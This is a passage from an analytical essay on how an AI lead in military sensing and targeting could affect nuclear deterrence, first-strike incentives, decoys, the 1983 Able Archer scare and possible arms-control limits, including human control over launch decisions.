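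Those who favour the finder reply that it is hard to fool many sensors at once. If a decoy has a 70% chance of fooling each sensor, it will fool four independent sensors 24% of the time and eight only 6% of the time. With eight sensors, about 26 of 450 decoys would go undetected. RAND's 2022 study supports this view, finding that combining different kinds of sensor further reduces the risk from inputs designed to hide objects from AI.

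They also expect the leader to adapt faster. Maurin, despite his interest in selling decoys, accepts that software trained on confirmed examples will recognise a fake it has seen before. Suppose the laggard introduces a new decoy every 90 days. If the leader needs 60 days to learn to recognise it, the decoys work two-thirds of the time. If better AI cuts that to ten days, they work 11% of the time, and a leader planning an attack can wait until its software recognises the latest decoy.

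The two views rest on different assumptions about the laggard's own AI. In Geist's argument, the laggard needs models good enough to predict how its forces look to the leader's sensors and to coordinate hundreds of decoys, but it doesn't need to match the leader. The opposing argument assumes that the laggard can't test its decoys against anything like the leader's models, so it may not discover a flaw in the decoys until the missiles arrive.

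Geist's assumption is reasonable for China, whose models are by some estimates only 90 days behind American ones. It is less certain for a country like Iran, although Probasco notes that even Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases. A country that was years behind and had no access to such models would be much worse off.

The leader can lose some of these contests and still find most of an army, but it has to win nearly all of them to disarm a nuclear rival. Geist's view is therefore stronger for nuclear forces, even if many sensors would expose most decoys.

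### Saving the best trick

A leader can train its software only on the deceptions it has discovered, and the laggard may be holding back a better one. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) worked out when a state should use a resource that it may lose by using, such as a double agent, a broken code or a sudden change in normal procedures. The British faced this choice with Ultra. In Axelrod's model, the stakes vary from one occasion to the next, and the best policy is to save the resource until the stakes reach a certain threshold.

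Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, extended the model. The value of a trick, V, is

V = p × G / [(1 − wP) + p × w × (P − S)]

where p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year and G is the average gain when they do. P is the chance that an unused trick will still work next year, S is the chance that a used one will, and w reduces the value of later gains.

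Suppose the stakes each year are equally likely to be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Also suppose that the trick works only once (S = 0) but never expires if unused (P = 1), and that a gain next year is worth 90% of the same gain today (w = 0.9).

| Lowest stakes at which the state uses the trick | Value of the trick |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 17.0 |
| 16 | 20.0 |
| 32 | 21.3 |

The state should wait for the biggest occasion, because the trick is then worth twice as much as if it were used at once. If the stakes instead range from 1 to 6, the state should use the trick at a 5 or a 6, because the best occasion is no longer so much better than the rest. A state can also wait too long. In a dice game in Axelrod's original article, where the player pays to keep waiting, accepting any roll of three or more earns $8.25 on average, but holding out for a six loses $3.

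A good record of seeing through a rival's deceptions is therefore weak evidence of seeing through all of them. Suppose analysts think there is a 50% chance that a rival has a hidden trick, which it would use only in a crisis that comes about once in 50 years. They then see through every deception it tries for ten years. Even if the rival has the trick, there is an 82% chance that no such crisis occurs in that time, so the analysts should lower their estimate that it has one only from 50% to 45%.

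Deceivers can also hide their capabilities during a single battle. Shishika, Von Moll and colleagues (2024), in *Deception in Differential Games*, studied two attackers racing towards a target guarded by a defender with one gun turret, who does not know their top speed. If the attackers are slow, the defender can stop both by turning the turret towards the right one first. If they are fast, turning towards that one first lets both through, while turning towards the other stops exactly one. Fast attackers can sometimes gain by moving slowly at first, because the defender then has to guess their top speed.

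A leader with very good AI can make it riskier for the laggard to wait. If the leader has an even chance each year of discovering the unused trick (P = 0.5), the laggard in the example above should use it whenever the stakes reach 8. The leader would then see more of its rival's tricks in minor crises, and the leader's record would become better evidence. But the leader can't easily know how long undiscovered tricks will stay hidden.

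Axelrod concluded that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large. He also thought that better observation technology might increase the potential for deception, perhaps because a rival gains more by fooling sensors that a state trusts. An attempt to disarm a laggard would be among the highest-stakes events it could face, so an attacker should expect decoys that are new to its software.

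## Whether one-sided transparency encourages a first strike

A leader that could find most of its rival's nuclear weapons might still hesitate to attack, because the few it had missed could do terrible damage. It would hesitate less if it thought the rival was about to attack first. The rival might foresee this and fire early, or let a machine decide when to fire. These reactions are relevant to premise 5, that the leader can disarm or coerce its rival before the rival reacts. They would be dangerous even if premise 5 is false, because both states might act on fear alone.

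### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed this danger in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958). In a later book version, Schelling (1980) imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

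A simple model shows when a government would do the same. If it waits, the rival attacks with probability q, and being struck first costs L1. If it attacks, striking first costs L2 on average. Attacking is cheaper when q × L1 is greater than L2, or

q > L2 / L1

Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, called this threshold the "critical risk". Suppose L1 is 100 and L2 is 60. The government should attack only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 60%. If better targeting cuts L2 to 10, a chance above 10% is enough.

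Such a low L2 is hard to achieve. If a single surviving submarine or launcher would do as much damage as a full attack, the threshold equals the chance that at least one of the 30 hidden weapons in the earlier example survives.

| Chance of finding each weapon | Threshold for attacking |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.79 |
| 99% | 0.26 |
| 99.65% | 0.10 |

The last few percentage points of accuracy therefore matter most. They are also the hardest to verify, and a president who overestimated that accuracy would be too willing to attack.

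Schelling expected each side's fear to increase the other's, but his first model did not produce this spiral. In the model, both sides know the chance that each will attack by mistake or irrationally. With his example values, both wait when that chance is 20% for each, and both attack once it passes 50% for either side. Below that threshold, knowing that the other side is afraid does not add to the danger.

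He did get a spiral when he added imperfect warning systems. A crew that demands less evidence before reacting will miss fewer attacks but mistake more seagulls for bombers. If each side lowers its standard of evidence when it feels threatened, it becomes more likely to attack on a false alarm, which makes the other side feel more threatened. Suppose each side's chance of attacking in a crisis is 2% plus half of the other side's chance. Both chances settle at 4%. If each side adds nine-tenths instead of half, they settle at 20%.

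The political scientist Robert Powell later argued that no such spiral exists between rational adversaries. His argument may hold for governments that calculate perfectly, but it is less reassuring when officials have a few minutes to interpret a radar screen.

### Seeing that no attack is coming

Better surveillance can also make a first strike less likely by lowering q. Suppose that at the start of a crisis the leader thinks there is a 5% chance that its rival is about to attack. Its sensors and software detect preparations for an attack 95% of the time, and raise a false alarm 10% of the time when there are none. If they detect nothing, the leader's estimate falls to about 0.3%, which gives it less reason to strike first.

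An alarm raises the chance that the rival is planning to attack to 33%. A leader with a 60% threshold for striking first would still wait, but one with a 10% threshold would attack, and two-thirds of the time the rival would have had no such plans. If better analysis cut the false-alarm rate to 1%, an alarm would raise the chance to 83%, and mistaken attacks would fall from about one crisis in ten to one in a hundred. An AI lead could therefore make war less likely if it improved warning more than it improved targeting.

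The leader may still get little warning of an attack, because missiles that are always ready to fire need little visible preparation and the rival's president may decide only minutes before the launch. One-sided transparency also reassures only the leader, because the laggard can't see the leader's forces. Schelling, who wrote of "secrets we prefer not to keep", thought that a state with no plans to attack should want its enemy to see that it has none.

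### What a frightened laggard might do

Better targeting by the leader also gives the laggard more reason to strike first, because being struck first would do it more damage. Ellsberg described a similar effect in 1960, when the United States was considering placing exposed missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could have destroyed the missiles in a surprise attack, so they would have added little to American retaliation, but they would have made an American first strike more powerful. The Soviet Union would therefore have had more to lose by waiting and more reason to expect an attack.

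A laggard may be under less pressure to strike first than the common phrase "use it or lose it" suggests, because if it can't disarm the leader, it will suffer retaliation for firing first. If it would lose 90 by firing first and 100 by being struck first, it should wait unless it is more than 90% sure that an attack is coming. Pimpale also expects very accurate, low-yield weapons to make a disarming strike possible with tens of thousands of deaths instead of tens of millions. A government expecting that kind of strike would lose far more of its people by firing first. It might still do so if it cared more about staying in power than about those deaths.

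Launch on warning is a less drastic choice, in which the laggard waits until its sensors detect incoming missiles, then fires before they land. This avoids starting a war deliberately but makes a false alarm much more dangerous. Pimpale notes that a submarine's missile on a low trajectory could travel 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. If detecting it took two minutes and sending the launch order took four, the president would have four minutes to decide. If a country has one serious false alarm a year and a 1% chance of acting on each, the chance of an accidental launch over 20 years is 18%. If haste raises the chance of acting on each alarm to 5%, the chance over 20 years rises to 64%.

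A laggard can also arrange to retaliate even if its leaders are killed or cut off. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to watch for a nuclear attack and pass launch authority to a lower-ranking officer if it could not reach the leadership. Russia has reportedly kept the system, according to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, and North Korea declared in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. Such arrangements could reduce the pressure to fire early, since killing the laggard's president would no longer prevent retaliation. They would not help if the leading state could destroy the launchers, and they leave fewer people to catch an error.

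A state might also automate its launch decisions to make its threats more believable. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens a nuclear attack if NATO intervenes. Some respondents, chosen at random, read a version in which a computer would launch the attack automatically. Automation made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat and the politicians nine points more likely to support backing down.

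The politicians did not, on average, find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain about the risk, and that some preferred not to take it. A survey can't show what a cabinet would do in a war, and a state would have trouble proving that its system was switched on and that it wasn't bluffing. But the result fits Schelling's older idea that a state can threaten a war it would never choose by creating a risk it doesn't fully control. A 1% risk of war each week adds up to almost 10% over ten weeks. A laggard that could no longer rely on a deliberate threat might turn to this kind of threat instead.

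Finally, the laggard could act before the gap widens. Pimpale lists disrupting the leader's supply chain, poisoning its data, sabotaging its training runs and, at the extreme, attacking data centres or researchers. He thinks these would work only if the laggard acted early, so it would have to decide before it knew how large the lead would become.

### Why transparency might not lead to a bargain

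Bargaining theorists ask why states fight when they could settle. Fearon points out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war is costly, so some agreement should leave both sides better off than fighting. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, each has an even chance of winning a war, and war would cost each of them 20. Each expects to gain 30 from fighting, so both should prefer any division that gives each more than 30.

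Fearon gives two main reasons why rational states might still fight. The first is that each side has private information about its strength or resolve, which it has reason to hide or exaggerate. The second is a commitment problem, in which at least one side cannot convincingly promise to keep an agreement. Transparency should reduce the first problem, but it can make the second worse.

One-sided transparency may not even solve the first problem. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Japan had a far better intelligence service than Russia and a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in north-east Asia. Japan's chief of staff gave it an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Russia's leaders were confident that Japan would not dare, so they refused to compromise. Japan could not correct them before it attacked, because they would not have believed a boast, and explaining how it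 planned to win would have spoiled the plan.

A leader that had located its rival's missiles would face the same difficulty. The rival might bargain too hard if the leader kept quiet, but would move the missiles if the leader proved what it knew. Fearon also knew of no clear case in which a government concluded from an opponent's firmness in a crisis that the opponent was militarily stronger than expected. The rival may therefore mistake the leader's confidence for a bluff.

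The advantage of striking first creates a commitment problem. Let p₁ be a state's chance of winning if it attacks, p₂ its chance if the other side attacks, and c₁ and c₂ the two sides' costs of war as shares of what they are fighting over. No peaceful division is stable if

p₁ − p₂ > c₁ + c₂

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100, and war would do each of them 20 worth of damage. The leader has an 80% chance of winning if it attacks first but only 30% if the laggard does. The leader would then want at least 60 to stay at peace and the laggard at least 50, so no division would satisfy both. Now suppose the leader can see an attack coming, and has a 90% chance of winning if it strikes first and 85% if the laggard does. The leader would demand at least 70, but the laggard would accept almost any share rather than fight, so they could agree on a division.

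The dangerous kind of transparency helps only the side that strikes first. For example, finding missile launchers in their garrisons loses much of its value once the launchers disperse. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. He found that even in July 1914, when European leaders thought the advantage was large, its main effect was to leave less room for agreement.

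While power is still shifting, a different commitment problem can lead to preventive war. Suppose the disputed territory is worth 1 a year, and both states value next year's gains at 90% of this year's. The laggard would win a war half the time today but only a fifth of the time next year. Fighting now would bring it 5 on average, minus the damage it suffered in the war. The leader could offer it the whole territory this year, but would demand nearly all of it back once it was stronger. The laggard would therefore rather fight unless the damage came to at least 4. A nuclear war would do far more damage than that, but the laggard might suffer less if it only sabotaged a data centre.

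Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not necessarily an attack. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies this reasoning to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops it.

The risk of a first strike also depends on how well the laggard can see the shift in power. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, studied shifts that come from military investment. If a rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace holds. If it can't, a state may be tempted to arm in secret, and its rival may attack without conclusive evidence. Better analysis of existing intelligence is about as hard to see as an investment can be, so a laggard might miss a breakthrough or suspect one that had not happened.

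Uncertainty can also restrain a laggard. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that have to estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities, and finds that standard models predict too many wars because they assume states know how power will shift. The Modern War Institute essay likewise suggests that doubt about who is ahead may weaken the urge to strike first, although the same doubt may also fuel an arms race. Debs and Monteiro's result differs, probably because the effect of uncertainty depends on what the laggard is unsure about. A government can wait if it doubts the lead will matter, but it has more reason to strike if it suspects a rival has a secret programme to disarm it.

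### The war scare of 1983

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. The Strategist's *America's greatest intelligence failure?* reports that the United States was then deploying Pershing II missiles in Europe that could reach Moscow in five to six minutes, and that President Ronald Reagan had begun a missile-defence programme. Soviet leaders therefore had reason to fear both a sudden attack and the loss of their ability to retaliate.

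During the exercise, the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its forces and suspended air traffic, according to The Week's *Newly declassified documents reveal how America missed a major nuclear war scare*. In 1990 a presidential intelligence advisory board reviewed the episode in a top-secret report, which has since been released. According to The World (2015), the board thought Soviet leaders had believed the United States was seeking decisive superiority. The board concluded that Washington might have unintentionally put relations on a "hair trigger".

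Experts still disagree about how close the two sides came to war. The CIA played down the danger in a 1984 review, and sceptics have called Able Archer too routine to frighten anyone. But a collection from the National Security Archive (2013), a research group, showed that the exercise had at least four features that previous ones lacked. The Archive later got the 1990 report released, and considers it the strongest evidence that the danger was real.

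The board's judgment carries weight because it had access to secret American files that outside historians did not have. But those files are indirect evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. The board also relied on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer spying for Britain, whose reports of Soviet fear reached the West early in 1984. The military measures could have been preparations for an expected attack or ordinary caution during a large NATO exercise. The Soviet forces stood down when the exercise ended.

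The episode is fairly good evidence that a laggard can become afraid without the leader noticing. In the same decade, an American admiral said his staff knew exactly where Soviet submarines were, yet American officials missed or disputed the signs of Soviet alarm. Such a leader would set q too low and might hold an exercise or move forces when the laggard was most afraid. But the Soviet Union did not attack, which suggests that the prospect of retaliation still restrained its leaders.

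AI could create similar scares even if it never made a disarming strike possible. Winter-Levy and Lalwani, who expect second-strike forces to survive, told Rodriguez that AI could still lead to arms races, riskier nuclear postures and dangerously short response times. If AI improves faster than a rival can adapt, the rival may be vulnerable for a year or two, and both sides may know the opportunity is temporary. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also note that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the United States had nuclear weapons. That precedent could give a lagging state some reassurance, but its generals would probably still plan for a less restrained president.

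### Would a leader accept limits?

The lagging state can reduce the danger by making its weapons harder to destroy. Ellsberg favoured replacing exposed weapons with submarines and hardened or mobile missiles, because these raise the enemy's expected losses without making their owner much more effective at surprise attack. Good decoys do the same. Schelling also argued that larger arsenals could be safer. Suppose a state needs to have at least 100 missiles left after an attack. His figures assume that each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying its target, and the last column shows what happens if better targeting raises that to 90%.

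| Missiles the defender has | Missiles the attacker needs at 50% | Missiles the attacker needs at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | about 200 | about 110 |
| 400 | about 800 | about 330 |
| 800 | about 2,400 | about 780 |

Against a defender with 800 missiles, the attacker needs three times as many at 50%, but slightly fewer than 800 at 90%. In the 90% case, adding missiles would help the state that is behind only if it could build them about as cheaply as the leader, and Pimpale expects an AI lead to prevent that.

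Shared observation could reduce fear on both sides. In 1955 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed "open skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would let each other photograph their territory from the air. Schelling distinguished inspections meant to catch a cheat from those that let a state prove its innocence. The second kind may be easier in a crisis, because a state that isn't attacking wants to be believed. It could, for example, fly its bombers where the other side's radar would show them turning back.

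But inspectors may also learn how to attack. A visit to count launchers, for instance, might reveal the roads they use. Schelling recalled that hurricane winds had once grounded a very large part of the American bomber force. He thought it much better for an enemy to know only that such things happened, not exactly when. A state has to reveal enough to show that it is complying with an arms control agreement, but not so much that it endangers its security. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this conflict is the main reason arms control is so rare.

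An AI lead would probably make this conflict worse. The leader could combine an inspector's photographs with years of intercepts and learn far more from them than the laggard could from equal access. The laggard might therefore reject an agreement whose terms looked balanced. According to War on the Rocks, some earlier nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable, but a race that might give one side a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

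Limits on tracking submarines would address the most dangerous kind of transparency. Schelling thought the US Navy should search hard for ways to detect submarines while hoping that none existed, since submarines that nobody could find would let both sides wait instead of striking first. Two states could agree not to trail each other's missile submarines or place sensors near their patrol areas. A navy might notice drones following its submarines out of port, but it could not check whether the other side was using better software to analyze old sonar recordings.

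Pimpale suggests that a treaty could cap satellite constellations, missile interceptors or the computing power used for military research. He doubts that a leader would sign, because only the laggard would gain. This overlooks the leader's interest in not being attacked by mistake. In Fearon's model of preventive war, a rising state can benefit from limiting its new strength if this persuades its rival not to fight. Schelling made the same point with the example of two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. A leader that wanted only security might accept such limits, but one that wanted to coerce its rival would be giving up the advantage it hoped to use.

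Rules on launch decisions would require a leader to give up less. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls for a formal commitment to human control, automatic "firebreaks" in command systems that would block AI-enabled escalation, and a move away from prompt retaliation. The United States and China have already agreed informally not to automate nuclear decisions. Schwartz and Horowitz want a binding ban that includes more countries, though they accept that verifying it might be impossible. When Kimball wrote in September, the Trump administration had not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear arms since the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February. A laggard might also be reluctant to give up prompt retaliation while the leader kept getting better at finding its missiles.
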